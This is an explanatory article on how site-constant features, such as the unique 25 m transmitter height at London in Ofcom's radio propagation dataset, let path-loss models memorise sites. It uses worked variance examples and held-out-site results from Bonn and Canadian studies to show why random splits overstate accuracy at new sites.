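# Site-identifying features in machine learning: how unique equipment heights let models memorise locations, and whether adding noise helps

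## What it means for a feature to identify a site

A machine-learning model that predicts from measurements usually learns from a table in which each row is one measurement and the columns hold the inputs, or features. Often all the rows come from a few places, such as radio masts, river catchments or hospitals, with thousands of rows from each. Some features then have the same value in every row from a place, and if no other place has that value, it identifies the place. A model can learn to associate the value with whatever is peculiar about the results there. This improves its score at the places in its training data but gives it no reliable basis for predicting elsewhere. The problem occurs in many fields, but radio offers an unusually clear example because one widely used public dataset contains a feature that identifies exactly one of its sites.

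The dataset comes from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, whose *UK radiowave propagation measurement data for frequencies below 6 GHz* (2019) describes how it was collected. Between 2015 and 2018, a crew parked a van with a transmitter at a fixed spot in each of seven areas (Boston in Lincolnshire, London, Merthyr Tydfil, Nottingham, Scar Hill in the Cairngorms, Southampton and Stevenage) and drove a car around the neighbourhood to record the received signal strength. They collected 8.2 million records at six frequencies between 449 and 5850 MHz. At every site the crew raised the van's antenna to 17 m on an extendable mast. In London they parked the van on a raised structure, so the antenna was 25 m above the ground. The car's antenna was at 1.5 m throughout. ECC (2024), a British submission to a European spectrum committee, repeats both London figures.

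The data contain only two transmitter heights, 17 m and 25 m, and only London has the 25 m height. This is easy to miss in the later literature. Ethier and Châteauvert (2024) write in *Machine Learning-Based Path Loss Modeling with Simplified Features* that transmitter height "varies from 17 to 25 meters", which gives the correct minimum and maximum but wrongly suggests that there are values in between.

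Researchers commonly test models on these data by training on all the cities but one and predicting the one left out. They usually exclude Scar Hill, since Ethier and Châteauvert found no public elevation data detailed enough for it, which leaves six cities. Suppose transmitter height is among the inputs. If the test city is Boston, Merthyr Tydfil, Nottingham, Southampton or Stevenage, the training data consist of London at 25 m and four other cities at 17 m. Height then separates London from the rest perfectly and carries no other information. If the test city is London, all five training cities are at 17 m, so the model can learn nothing from height and has never seen London's 25 m. A decision tree cannot split on a constant, so it will ignore height. A neural network may keep some leftover weight on height, which training at a single height cannot determine, and this will shift all its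 London predictions by an arbitrary amount.

### A cause as well as a name

Antenna height affects radio signals, so deleting it from the model could discard useful information. Explaining this effect requires defining the outcome that these models predict.

Path loss is the weakening of a radio signal between transmitter and receiver, in decibels (dB). The decibel scale is logarithmic: every 10 dB of loss divides the power by ten. The International Telecommunication Union sets the formal definition. ITU's *The concept of transmission loss for radio links* (2019) uses the term "basic transmission loss" for the ratio between the power that the transmitting antenna radiates and the power that would be available at the receiver if both antennas were ideal ones, equally sensitive in all directions. The quantity has two parts:

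L_b = L_bf + L_m, with L_bf = 20 log₁₀(4πd/λ)

Here L_bf is the loss in empty space, which depends only on the distance d and the wavelength λ, and L_m is the additional loss from everything in the way or nearby, such as hills, buildings, trees and reflections. Doubling the distance adds 6 dB to L_bf. At the median distance in the Ofcom data, about 8 km, L_bf is between 104 and 126 dB, depending on frequency. The median measured loss, according to Ethier and Châteauvert, is 160 dB, and in 98.5% of the records something blocks the straight line between the antennas. L_m is therefore the harder part to predict.

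Antenna height affects L_m. If a car is on flat ground 1 km from the mast, with a 12 m building halfway between them, the straight line from a 17 m antenna to the car passes the halfway point at about 9 m and hits the building. From a 25 m antenna, the line passes at about 13 m and clears it. Height matters even without obstacles. In a standard flat-ground approximation, which adds the direct ray to one reflected off the ground, received power at long range grows with the square of the transmitter's height, so going from 17 m to 25 m would reduce path loss by about 3.3 dB. Central London is not a flat plain, and the true figure there could be quite different, but an engineer would rightly object to a model that could not take height into account.

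London also differs from the other cities in ways unrelated to the mast. Ofcom describes it as having large areas of dense and high-rise building, which none of the others have. If London's losses are higher or lower than the other inputs would suggest, a model that uses height can attribute the whole difference to it. No other site is at 25 m, and London has no measurements at 17 m, so the data cannot separate the effect of the mast from the effect of the city. London's 604,417 records do not help, since they all have the same height.

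How height is measured affects whether it tells a model about the physics of path loss or merely identifies the site. Path loss depends on the positions of the antennas and the terrain relative to one another, so raising them all by 100 m would not change it. *Site-specific Deep Learning Path Loss Models based on the Method of Moments* (2023) builds this fact into its training. Height above sea level is nevertheless a natural way to store the data. Dempsey, Ethier and Yanikomeroglu (2024), in *Map-Based Path Loss Prediction in Multiple Cities Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, obtain it by adding the height of the terrain to Ofcom's antenna heights. The transmitters at Merthyr Tydfil and Scar Hill both had 17 m masts, but they stood on ground about 325 m and 520 m above sea level, so their antennas were at roughly 342 m and 537 m. Their shared mast height does not distinguish the two sites,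 but height above sea level identifies each almost perfectly, despite having no physical effect of its own.

### Sites, site effects and two ways of testing

A *site* is a place or installation that contributes many rows of data, in this case one position of the van. A *site-constant feature* is an input that has the same value in every row from a site. A *site-identifying feature* is a site-constant feature, or a combination of them, whose value is unique or nearly unique to one site. For example, a combination of two features with five values each can distinguish up to twenty-five sites, even if each individual value occurs at several sites.

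Ofcom's files contain ordinary examples of such features. Each file covers one site and frequency, and its header lists values that apply to every row: the site's name, the transmitter's latitude and longitude, the frequency, the two antenna heights, the radiated power and the receiver's noise floor. The receiver's height is site-constant but can't identify a site, because it is 1.5 m everywhere. The noise floor depends on the frequency and is the same at all seven sites. Radiated power, however, takes seven different values at the seven sites at 1802.5 MHz, from 45.5 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) at Merthyr Tydfil to 48.7 dBm at Stevenage. Ofcom supplies it so that users can convert received power into path loss, and after the conversion it has no further bearing on the answer. If it were left in the table as an input, the model could use it to identify every site.

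A feature that identifies a site lets the model store the *site effect*, the part of the outcome that all rows from a site share and that the other inputs do not explain. This effect can have a physical cause. Dempsey and colleagues suspect that Stevenage, a relatively new town, is hard to predict partly because newer building materials affect radio waves differently. The effect can also come from how the data were collected. Stevenage was the first area in the campaign, and the car spent more of its time in built-up streets there than elsewhere. At Scar Hill, an amplifier in the receiver failed and its replacement had a higher gain. Ofcom corrected for this, but if a similar fault went uncorrected for a whole campaign, a model could not distinguish it from a property of the landscape.

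Whether a stored site effect helps or hurts the score depends on how the data are divided. A *random split* assigns rows to training and test data by chance, so every site appears in both. A *held-out-site test* uses test sites that contributed no training rows. Ethier and Châteauvert held out whole cities. They considered training on 80% of a city and testing on a separate 20% of it, but rejected this because too much of the same drive would remain in the training data. Other papers also hold out sites, at different scales. *Effective outdoor pathloss prediction* (2026) trains on simulated signals from three transmitters in central Tokyo and tests on those from a fourth. *Channel Knowledge Maps for FR3 UAV Base Stations* (2026), which deals with base stations carried by drones, assigns 37 cities to training, 15 to development checks and 14 to the final test.

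The Tokyo case also shows that the sample size for a feature that varies only between sites is the number of sites, not the number of rows. Each transmitter supplies about 36,000 records per frequency, but such a feature can take at most three values in training.

The usual score in this field is the *root mean squared error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared prediction error. It gives the typical size of an error in the units of the outcome, here dB, and weights large errors more heavily than small ones. Two predictions that miss by 1 dB and 7 dB have an RMSE of 5 dB, although the average miss is 4 dB.

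### Codes, attributes and quantities that vary by row

The most direct way to identify a site is to label it in the data table, either with a code such as "site 4" or with a separate yes-or-no column for each site. Such a label is unlikely to be mistaken for a physical measurement. Its limitation is also obvious when the model is used in a new city, because the city has no code and whoever runs the model has to decide what to enter.

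A physical attribute that happens to be unique to each site can also identify it, but without causing an obvious failure at a new site. Every new mast has a height, so the model accepts the input and returns a figure in dB without indicating that the training data contained only one mast like it. The column heading, "transmitter height (m)", makes the input look like a measured influence on the signal. It may be one, but with so few sites, neither the heading nor the score on familiar cities can establish that.

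Quantities that vary from row to row within a site are much less useful for identifying it. The main example in the Ofcom literature is obstacle depth, the total length of the straight line from transmitter to receiver that passes through hills, buildings or trees. Ethier and Châteauvert illustrate it with a link that runs through 724 m of terrain and 381 m of other obstructions, for a depth of 1,105 m. The next link in the same city may have a depth of 50 m, and links in other cities will have depths near both figures, so a model has to use the number as a depth rather than to identify the city.

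Obstacle depth also retains much of the causal information in height. The calculation uses the heights of both antennas, so with a taller mast the line between them passes over more rooftops and the depth is smaller. The model therefore receives the influence of height through the geometry of each link, without the height value that could identify the site. Several models of the Ofcom data take this approach. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) uses only frequency, distance and obstacle depth. In *Environmental Feature Engineering and Statistical Validation for ML-Based Path Loss Prediction*, Ethier, Châteauvert and colleagues (2025) use eight inputs, which include the number of separate obstructions on the line and their average depth but not transmitter height. They do not present this as a defence against memorising, and their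 choice does not show that including height would have harmed the model.

The distinction is less clear for rich inputs. Dempsey and colleagues feed their network an image of the surface heights along each link, together with the line between the antennas. Every link in a city starts from the same antenna, so without rescaling, every image from that city would include that antenna's height above sea level. They rescale the heights in each image separately to run from 0 to 1, which removes the absolute level, and report that attempts to give the network the scale of the heights "yielded significant overfitting". Overfitting would be expected if the scale identified the site, but they give no figures for those attempts and do not trace the cause, and a network with seven million parameters could overfit for other reasons.

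### Memorising and extrapolating

A model can do badly at a new site without having memorised anything. One cause is extrapolation, which means predicting for input values beyond the range in the training data, where the data don't show how the outcome behaves. For example, a model trained on frequencies up to 5850 MHz may fail at 10 GHz. Memorised sites wouldn't explain that failure, because all the Ofcom sites used the same six frequencies, so frequency can't identify a site. Sparse data within the range causes similar problems. Dempsey and colleagues found an RMSE of 7.4 dB on links shorter than about 45 km and 12.0 dB on longer links, of which there were fewer than 800. They attribute the larger error to the scarcity of long links and the way their method compresses them.

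Memorising a site is a different fault from extrapolation, and it can occur well inside the range of the training data. A new 25 m mast in a Lincolnshire village would match a training height exactly, so the model would not be extrapolating in height. But if it had stored London's site effect under "25 m", it would apply that effect to the village. Intermediate heights are also a problem. A decision tree that separates 17 m from 25 m will commonly put its threshold half-way, at 21 m, and would then treat a 20 m mast as provincial and a 22 m mast as London. Ethier and colleagues also tested their model on ten Canadian regions whose antenna heights covered a range similar to the British one. Had height been an input, the model would have had to interpret those heights after training on only two values.

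By this standard, the Ofcom cities are a poor test of the harm. Only the 25 m height identifies a city, London, and no other city shares it, so the model never applies London's memorised correction to a held-out city. In five of the six tests, the held-out city is at 17 m and the training data includes four other cities at 17 m. The main effect of height is then to keep London's peculiarities out of the estimate, which may help as easily as hurt. In the sixth test, London is held out and all the training cities are at 17 m, so height could not identify any of them, and any error that arises through height is extrapolation. A model could have a respectable average across all six tests and still mispredict for the mast in the village. Data in which nearly every site has its own height would be a better test, because each held-out site's height would be close to one that identifies another site.

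### When memorising does no harm

Some models never have to predict for a new site. A network operator filling gaps in the coverage map around its existing masts will only ask about those masts, so each mast's site effect is real, stable information that the model ought to use. An explicit site code is then a sensible input, and a random split is close to the right test, provided the test points are as far from the training points as the gaps will be. In *Application of Machine Learning for Radiowave Propagation Modeling Below 6 GHz*, Bocus and Lodhi (2025), both at Ofcom, report excellent accuracy when the training data include all the test scenarios, and poor generalisation from purely data-driven models otherwise.

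Using height to identify a site is acceptable only while the site stays as it was. If the operator raises a familiar mast from 25 m to 30 m, or asks the model what would happen if it did, the prediction depends on the effect of height itself. A model that has used height only as an identifier has no basis for predicting that effect, even at a site where it has half a million measurements.

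## Why the feature looks useful in validation and fails at a new site

One equation is enough to explain why a site-identifying feature improves the score at familiar sites and worsens predictions elsewhere. Suppose the data contain N rows from J sites, and let y_ij be the outcome in row j of site i:

y_ij = f(x_ij) + b·h_i + u_i + e_ij

Here x_ij are the inputs that vary by row, such as distance and obstacle depth, and f is their effect on the outcome. The height h_i has one value per site, and b is the true effect of an extra metre of height. The site effect is u_i, and e_ij is noise that varies independently from row to row. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (Zhang, Do and Lee, 2026) uses a model of this kind for patients grouped by hospital.

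Predicting at a new site requires f and b. The effects of the old sites, u_i, don't help because the new site has its own effect. But the training score is the same whether a site's average comes from b or from u_i, so ordinary training doesn't separate the two.

### How heights turn into site averages

Suppose six masts are 15, 18, 22, 25, 30 and 40 m high. A decision tree can separate them all with five thresholds, at 16.5, 20, 23.5, 27.5 and 35 m. Separating J distinct heights takes J − 1 splits, since each split adds one group. A regression tree predicts the average training outcome in each group, and here each group is one site. The tree therefore stores b·h_i + u_i as a single number, and it would fit the training data just as well if the heights were shuffled among the sites.

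Other flexible models can do the same. A polynomial of degree five can pass through any six points, and so can a neural network with one hidden layer of five rectified linear units (units whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line). Practical networks are far larger. A straight line generally cannot pass through six points, so it stores less.

These models behave differently at heights that were not in the training data. If its thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring heights, the tree predicts the average for the site nearest in height, so a 28 m mast gets the same prediction as the 30 m one. A smooth curve may give a value between those of the two neighbouring sites, while a high-degree polynomial can give one well outside that range.

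### Six sites give six observations of height

Averaging the rows within each site removes most of the row noise and leaves J points, each with one height and one site effect. Extra rows make the points more precise but do not add any. Lin and Warren (2026), in *On the Need for Spatial Random Effects in Bayesian Regression Models*, derive the variance of a regression coefficient for data grouped by area. For an input that is constant within each area, with equal numbers of rows, independent site effects and known variances, their formula reduces to

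Var(b̂) = τ²/J + σ²/N

where b̂ is the estimate of b, τ² is the variance of the site effects, σ² is the variance of the row noise, and height is in units of its own standard deviation (SD). As N grows, the second term vanishes and the first stays put.

Suppose site effects and row noise both have an SD of 6 dB, so τ² and σ² are both 36. With six sites and 1,000 rows each, the estimated height effect has a variance of 6.006, or a standard error of 2.45 dB per SD of height. A million rows per site would still give 2.45 dB. Twelve sites with one row each and the same spread of heights would give the same standard error as those 6,000 rows, because 36/12 + 36/12 is also 6. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, count brain recordings the same way, treating 600 segments from 30 people as 30 independent units if the claim concerns new people.

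An ordinary regression that treats the 6,000 rows as independent would give a standard error of about 0.1 dB, which is more than twenty times too small. The ratio of the true variance to the reported variance is called the Moulton factor. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) gives it as 1 + (M − 1)ρ for groups of M rows, where ρ is the correlation between rows from the same group (0.5 in this example). A simulation in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) used 40 groups of 10 rows with a correlation of 0.771. The true variance was 7.94 times the reported variance for an input that was constant within groups, matching the formula, and 0.23 times for an input that varied only within groups. The number of rows can therefore be a reasonable guide to how precisely the data estimate the effect of distance, but it is a very poor guide for height.

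Economists usually deal with this by computing standard errors that allow for correlation within groups, but this correction needs many groups. According to *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), it doesn't converge on the right answer when the number of groups is fixed, however many rows each has, and it may need at least about 20 groups of equal size. The Ofcom campaign had only seven sites, well short of that number.

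A more basic problem than imprecision is that the data alone cannot determine b. Adding any number c to b and subtracting c·h_i from each site's effect leaves every fitted value unchanged. Estimating b therefore requires an assumption about the site effects, usually that they are unrelated to height. Both Zhang and colleagues and Lin and Warren make this assumption for their own inputs. It would fail if, say, operators put taller masts in districts with taller buildings, since the estimate of b would then include part of the effect of the buildings.

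Zhang and colleagues suggest separating within-site from between-site effects where the assumption is doubtful. That works for distance but not for height, which doesn't vary within a site. Lin and Warren found a similar contrast when they compared assuming that area effects are independent with assuming that neighbouring areas have similar effects. With enough rows per area, the choice stops mattering for an input that varies within areas, but it can still matter for one that doesn't, however many rows there are. An engineer could instead fix b from propagation theory, but that too brings in knowledge from outside the table.

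### A worked example

Now suppose that b = 0, so height has no effect. Six sites have different heights, and each has the same number of rows, enough to make the site averages practically exact. The model already has the correct f. Site effects are independent of one another and of height. The site effects and the row noise each have an SD of 6 dB.

A model that does not use height adds the average of the six site effects to every prediction. A copying model stores each site's own average and, at a new site, uses the average of the site nearest in height. The expected squared error is the sum of the variances of the independent errors, and its square root gives the expected RMSE.

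On a random split, the copying model's predictions include the effect of each test row's site, so its only error is the row noise, which has variance 36, and its RMSE is 6.0 dB. The error of the model that ignores height also includes the difference between the site's effect and the average of all six. This difference has variance 36 × (1 − 1/6) = 30, slightly below the site effects' variance of 36 because the site is itself part of the average. The total error variance is 30 + 36 = 66, which gives an RMSE of 8.1 dB.

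At a new site, the copying model applies the effect of an unrelated old site, so its error includes both sites' effects. These two effects and the row noise each contribute a variance of 36, for a total of 108, or an RMS error of 10.4 dB. The model without height can't predict the new site's effect either, but it uses an average of six old site effects, which has a variance of 36/6 = 6. Its total variance is 36 + 6 + 36 = 78, or an RMS error of 8.8 dB.

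The same arithmetic applies to two other models. A straight line fitted by least squares, with height as the input, stores part of the site effects. Its figure below for a new site assumes a mast one SD from the mean height. A model with an explicit site code can store each site's effect in full and use the average for an unknown code.

| Treatment of height or site | Random split: variance | RMSE | New site: variance | RMSE |
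|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores height | 66 | 8.1 dB | 78 | 8.8 dB |
| Straight line in height | 60 | 7.7 dB | 84 | 9.2 dB |
| Copies the site nearest in height | 36 | 6.0 dB | 108 | 10.4 dB |
| Site code, average if unknown | 36 | 6.0 dB | 78 | 8.8 dB |

Anyone who chose between the first three by their score on a random split would pick copying, which is the worst of them at a new site. Copying appears to gain 30 in variance on the random split, and it loses 30 at a new site. Both amounts equal τ²(1 − 1/J) for any number of sites J, so adding sites does not make the two tests agree as long as every site keeps a distinct height. The site code does well on both tests, so storing site effects is harmless in itself. Copying does badly at a new site because it applies the effect of another site whose mast happens to be a similar height.

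Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of the sum behind the 78, in which the error at a new site is estimation error plus variation between sites plus row noise. In their simulations the site effects had variance 4 and the row noise had variance 1, so no model could have a mean squared error below 5 at new sites. Trained on 10 sites, their mixed-effects model had a mean squared error of 5.47 with 200 rows in total and 5.45 with 1,000. With 1,000 rows from 50 sites, the error fell to 5.05. The formula used here gives 5.4 for 10 sites and 5.08 for 50, ignoring errors in the other coefficients.

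The example depends on b being zero. If height has a real effect, a model that ignores it makes larger errors at a new site, and copying from a mast of similar height removes some of that error. In the six-site case, the two approaches perform equally well when one SD of height changes the outcome by about 5 dB, assuming the nearest mast has almost exactly the right height. The flat-ground formula gives 3.3 dB for the whole step from 17 to 25 m. Copying would therefore be better on some data, but a random split cannot identify which, because it favours copying whatever the value of b.

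*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which walking speed identifies the person. Two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 m/s, two people with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2 m/s, and each contributes ten records. When the training data include other records from the same person, speed predicts the diagnosis with 100% accuracy. For new people, the expected accuracy is about 50%, because speed separates the fast healthy walker from the slow patient but not the two in between. A model that gave each person the diagnosis of whoever else was nearest in speed would get all four wrong.

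*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* objects that holding out whole people or sites makes the split depend on the data, so the training and test groups may no longer follow the same distribution. This is a fair reason not to assume that such a split is valid, but when a model is meant to predict at new sites, the difference between sites is part of the error it will face. Leaving out one of the six sites also reduces the training data, but this raises the expected variance for the model that ignores height only from 78 to 79.2, which adds less than 0.1 dB to the RMSE.

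### Early stopping, tuning and importance scores

Developers often use validation data to decide when to stop training, and the same fault then affects the model itself. Early stopping means halting when the error on validation rows no longer falls. Suppose that training has so far stored a fraction k of each site's departure from the average. In the six-site example, the expected squared errors are

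random split: 36 + 30(1 − k)²

new site: 78 + 30k²

As k rises from 0 to 1, the random-split error falls to 36 while the new-site error rises to 108. At k = 0.5, the RMSE is 6.6 dB on the random split and 9.2 dB at a new site. Someone validating on random rows would therefore keep training until the model had stored the site effects in full, even though a model that stored none of them would have the lowest error on held-out sites.

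Tuning works the same way, because settings such as the depth of a tree or the penalty on large weights help determine k. Random validation rows favour deep trees and weak penalties. Baygin and colleagues point out that if a developer chooses the settings on randomly divided rows and holds out whole groups only for the final test, the final score is valid, but the settings may still let the model exploit identity. They also warn that repeating a random split many times gives a stable estimate of the wrong quantity. In the example, the repetitions would keep returning 6.0 dB.

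Model-selection criteria that don't split the data can have the same problem. When rows are independent, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common formula for choosing between models, approximates the result of leaving out one row at a time. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) warns that leaving out single rows overestimates performance on new groups, and that AIC should be expected to approximate tests that leave out whole groups less well.

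Because of the same error, importance scores make height look like a major influence on the signal, although its effect is zero. Permutation importance measures how much worse the predictions become when an analyst shuffles one column of the test data. After shuffling, the copying model gives each row the average of a randomly chosen site. This is the right site one time in six, so the expected squared error is 36 + 72 × 5/6 = 96, and the RMSE rises from 6.0 to 9.8 dB. If the analyst shuffled heights among rows from several new sites, the error would stay at 108 on average and the importance would be zero.

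### The older problem of many-valued attributes

Early research on decision trees raised the suspicion that a model may favour a feature merely because it has many distinct values. Quinlan set out the problem in *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986). His method chose the attribute with the largest information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the class, in bits. On a medical task, this criterion had selected the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, over attributes that specialists thought more relevant. Quinlan explained that splitting one value of an attribute into two can never reduce its gain and usually increases it. In the extreme case, a random number that differs for every row has the highest possible gain, because it puts each row in its own branch.

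Quinlan's remedy, the gain ratio, divides the gain by the information in the attribute's own value. This divisor is 12.6 bits for a number unique to each of 6,000 rows, but only 2.6 bits for a height unique to each of six sites with equal numbers of rows. An evenly divided yes-or-no attribute has a divisor of 1 bit, so the penalty for identifying a site is mild. White and Liu (1994), in *Bias in Information-Based Measures in Decision Tree Induction*, found by simulation that the gain ratio still favours attributes with many values. They preferred measures based on the chi-square distribution, which adjust for the number of values.

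Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* that the bias remains even when every split has only two branches, which Quinlan thought would remove it. An attribute with two categories allows one two-way split, while an unordered attribute with four allows seven, and the best of seven is more likely to look good by luck. They simulated 120 independent rows with five inputs, one continuous and four with between 2 and 20 categories. Even when no input was related to the outcome, standard random forests selected those with more categories more often. Gini importance, which adds up the improvement from each split, showed the strongest bias. Permutation importance was right on average but varied most for the inputs with many categories.

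The bias also affected predictions. When only the two-category input mattered and its effect was strong, standard forests misclassified 40% of new cases, compared with 34% for forests built from trees without the bias on subsamples drawn without replacement.

The preference for features with many possible splits that Strobl and colleagues found does not fully explain the trouble with antenna height. Six ordered heights allow only five thresholds, whereas distance may allow thousands, so this preference would work against height. Their misleading inputs also looked useful only by chance, which testing on new rows would reveal. A site effect is real and recurs in every row from the site, so height still looks useful when a random split puts rows from the same site in both training and validation.

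The standard corrections are therefore unlikely to help. Strobl and colleagues recommend trees that choose inputs by a significance test adjusted for the number of categories. With 1,000 rows per site, differences of 6 dB between sites would be highly significant in a test that treats the rows as independent. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, also correct Gini importance for the number of categories, but this does not remove a real difference between six sites.

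### How ordinary attributes identify a site together

Combinations of shared values quickly become unique as attributes are added. Suppose 50 sites are described by independent attributes, each with ten equally common values. With one attribute, a given site has a 0.6% chance of having a unique value. The chance that its combination of values is unique is 61% with two attributes and 95% with three. Real attributes are often correlated, which lowers these figures, but a table with mast height, ground elevation, transmitter power and antenna tilt may still identify most of its sites. A tree still needs only J − 1 splits to isolate J sites, whichever columns it uses.

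Inputs that vary by row can also combine to identify a site. Nottingham and Boston are at almost the same latitude, and Boston, London and Stevenage are at nearly the same longitude, but latitude and longitude together identify the Ofcom city for almost any receiver. Even features whose values overlap heavily between sites can identify the site if there are enough of them. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and two sites' means differ by one within-site SD on each feature. The best rule for telling which of the two sites a row came from is wrong 31% of the time with one feature and 0.6% of the time with 25.

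Medical data provide direct evidence that classifiers can score above chance by recognising individuals. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on movement features identified participants with perfect accuracy when each person had records in both the training and test sets. The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses between participants, giving all of one person's records the same label. This removed any link between movement and autism, but classifiers tested on randomly held-out records still scored above chance, which they could do only by recognising the person.

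*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) applied a similar method to depression. It trained a classifier to recognise people from features of their brain recordings, without any diagnoses, and then looked up the diagnosis of whichever person the classifier named. This separated depressed from healthy participants perfectly. A model trained on the diagnoses scored 0.9996 when segments from the same people were in the training data and 0.939 on people it had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features therefore carried information about depression as well as identity, but the score on familiar people could not show how much of each the model had used.

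## Tests on transmitters the model has never seen

The six-mast example in the previous section used invented site effects. Checking whether real radio models behave the same way requires scoring the same model twice, once on a random split and once on transmitters left out of training. In *A Systematic Sample Size Analysis of ML-Based Path Loss Prediction for LPWAN*, Bitterling, Nettersheim and colleagues (2026) did this for a sensor network in Bonn. Each of their models had at least one input that could identify the site.

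### Eight gateways in Bonn

The network uses LoRa, a low-power radio technology that lets devices send short messages over several kilometres to fixed stations called gateways. An earlier team had mounted devices on garbage trucks and recorded for 230 days how strongly nine gateways received their signals at 868 MHz. The signal travels from the vehicle to the fixed antenna, the reverse of the Ofcom campaign, but the fixed antenna is still the site. Bitterling and colleagues dropped one gateway and all measurements outside the city limits, removed duplicates and merged measurements from almost the same spot. This left 64,294 rows from eight gateways.

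They compared a random forest with a nearest-neighbour model. The random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had eleven inputs, most of them from a laser-scanned terrain map: the height of each antenna above sea level, the distance, the free-space loss, the compass direction and vertical angle from each end to the other, and three figures for how high the receiving antenna would have to be to clear the obstacles by different margins. The nearest-neighbour model used only the latitude and longitude of the two ends. It predicts the loss on a link by averaging the losses on the k most similar training links, giving closer ones more weight. Of the 21 values of k tried between 1 and 351, k = 31 gave the lowest validation error.

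Each gateway has unique coordinates, so the nearest-neighbour model could always distinguish the gateways. The forest probably could too, because eight antennas at different places in a city are unlikely to be at exactly the same height above sea level. Distance and compass direction together give the truck's position relative to the gateway, so a forest that has isolated a gateway by its height can learn a map of the losses around it rather than a single average.

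For the random split, the test set had 16,074 rows and the largest training set had 48,220. For the held-out test, Bitterling and colleagues trained on seven gateways and tested on the eighth, repeated this for every gateway, and averaged the eight results with equal weight.

| Model | Random split, RMSE | Held-out gateway, RMSE | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, terrain inputs | 6.34 dB | 8.92 dB | 2.58 dB |
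| 7 nearest neighbours, coordinates | 6.32 dB | 13.73 dB | 7.41 dB |
| 31 nearest neighbours, coordinates | 6.15 dB | 13.28 dB | 7.13 dB |

As in the six-mast example, choosing the model with the lowest random-split error gives the wrong one for a new gateway. The 31-neighbour model has the lowest error on the random split, but at a new gateway it is more than 4 dB worse than the forest. It leads on the random split only because of the amount of training data. With 500 training rows, the forest had the lower error there, at 7.74 dB against 8.47 dB, and it stayed ahead up to about 3,250 rows. Beyond that, the measurements around the old gateways were dense enough for the nearest-neighbour models to find a very similar link for most test rows, which doesn't help at a new gateway.

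It is fairly clear that the nearest-neighbour models fail because no training link ends at the new gateway, so the nearest neighbours are links from trucks in roughly the same area to other gateways. The models copy the losses on those links, although the signals travelled a different distance in a different direction. Some of the 7 dB rise therefore comes from using the wrong distance, a more basic error than applying another gateway's site effect.

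COST-Hata, a standard formula that is decades old and uses no data from Bonn, had an RMSE of 12.39 dB on the random split's test rows. The nearest-neighbour models did worse than that at new gateways. The best formula, which came from an earlier study of the same measurements, had an RMSE of 9.68 dB. The forest's RMSE at new gateways was lower, at 8.92 dB, but the comparison is only approximate because the two figures weight the gateways differently.

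### Three difficult gateways

The forest's error varied widely between gateways. For five of the eight, the held-out RMSE was between 6.6 and 7.6 dB. The overall mean implies that these five averaged 7.1 dB, about 0.8 dB above the random split. The other three reached 10.4, 11.2 and 14.2 dB and account for about four-fifths of the total rise in error over the random split. Two of these three have unusual antenna heights, 55 m and 30 m, and the third has a long mean link distance of 4.9 km.

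This pattern could come from a forest using height to identify gateways, or from its inability to extrapolate. When the 55 m gateway is held out, the training data may contain no antenna of similar height. A forest's prediction stops changing with height above the highest height threshold in its trees, so even a forest that had learned the true effect of height from the other gateways could not extend it to a much taller mast. The same applies to links longer than most of those in training.

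Bonn lies about 60 m above sea level, so the 55 m and 30 m figures must be heights above the ground, whereas the forest used heights above sea level. A tall mast on low ground could have an ordinary height above sea level. Without the eight values for height above sea level, we can't tell which gateways were outside the range of the training data.

Bitterling and colleagues did no causal analysis and call these traits "descriptive indicators rather than confirmed causes". They never retrained the forest without antenna height, which would have tested its effect directly. They also don't report random-split errors for each gateway. The random-split figure pools all test rows, so gateways with many measurements dominate it, while the held-out figure counts every gateway equally. If the three difficult gateways supplied few rows and were hard to predict even when the forest had trained on them,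 part of the rise in error comes from the change in averaging.

### Models that leave transmitter height out

Researchers at Canada's Communications Research Centre have built several models of the Ofcom data that use measurements of the obstacles on each link instead of transmitter height. Ethier and Châteauvert tested the effect of such measurements by holding out six UK cities in turn. With only frequency and distance as inputs, their neural network had an average RMSE of 12.4 dB. Adding obstacle depth reduced this to 7.5 dB, and splitting the depth into terrain and clutter (buildings and trees) reduced it to 7.3 dB.

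The London results suggest that almost all of the improvement came from removing an error common to the whole city. Without obstacle depth, the network underestimated London's path loss by a median of 7.7 dB. With it, the median error was about 1 dB, and the RMSE fell from 10.66 to 7.44 dB. The squared median error and the squared RMSE both fell by about 58 dB², which supports this explanation if the median error is close to the mean.

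A site effect is whatever the other inputs don't explain, so an input that varies by link can account for part of it in a way that can carry over to a new city. The model then has less to memorise through an identifying feature.

The network predicted London, despite its taller mast, about as well as the average city. Its error was largest in Stevenage, at 8.8 dB, although the mast there had the usual height. Ethier and Châteauvert also fitted a simple formula with four constants to the same three inputs, and its error averaged 8.0 dB. Four constants are too few to store a separate average for each of the five training cities at every frequency and distance, whereas a network has more parameters with which to do so. If memorising cities had made the network's predictions worse, the formula should have done better in new cities, but its error was 0.5 dB higher.

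Ethier, Châteauvert and colleagues (2025), in *Path Loss Prediction Using Machine Learning with Extended Features*, added three more measurements of each link: the distance from the last obstacle to the receiver, the number of separate obstacles, and the spread of their positions. They used 180,000 rows from each city and trained the network 20 times for each held-out city. The average RMSE was 6.95 dB. The last two inputs improved predictions in every area except Merthyr Tydfil, the only hilly suburban one.

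Holding out British cities cannot show whether a model relies on patterns specific to one measurement team or country. Ethier and colleagues therefore trained on all six cities and tested on more than 120,000 measurements from ten Canadian regions, ranging from dense urban to rural. The RMSE was 6.79 dB.

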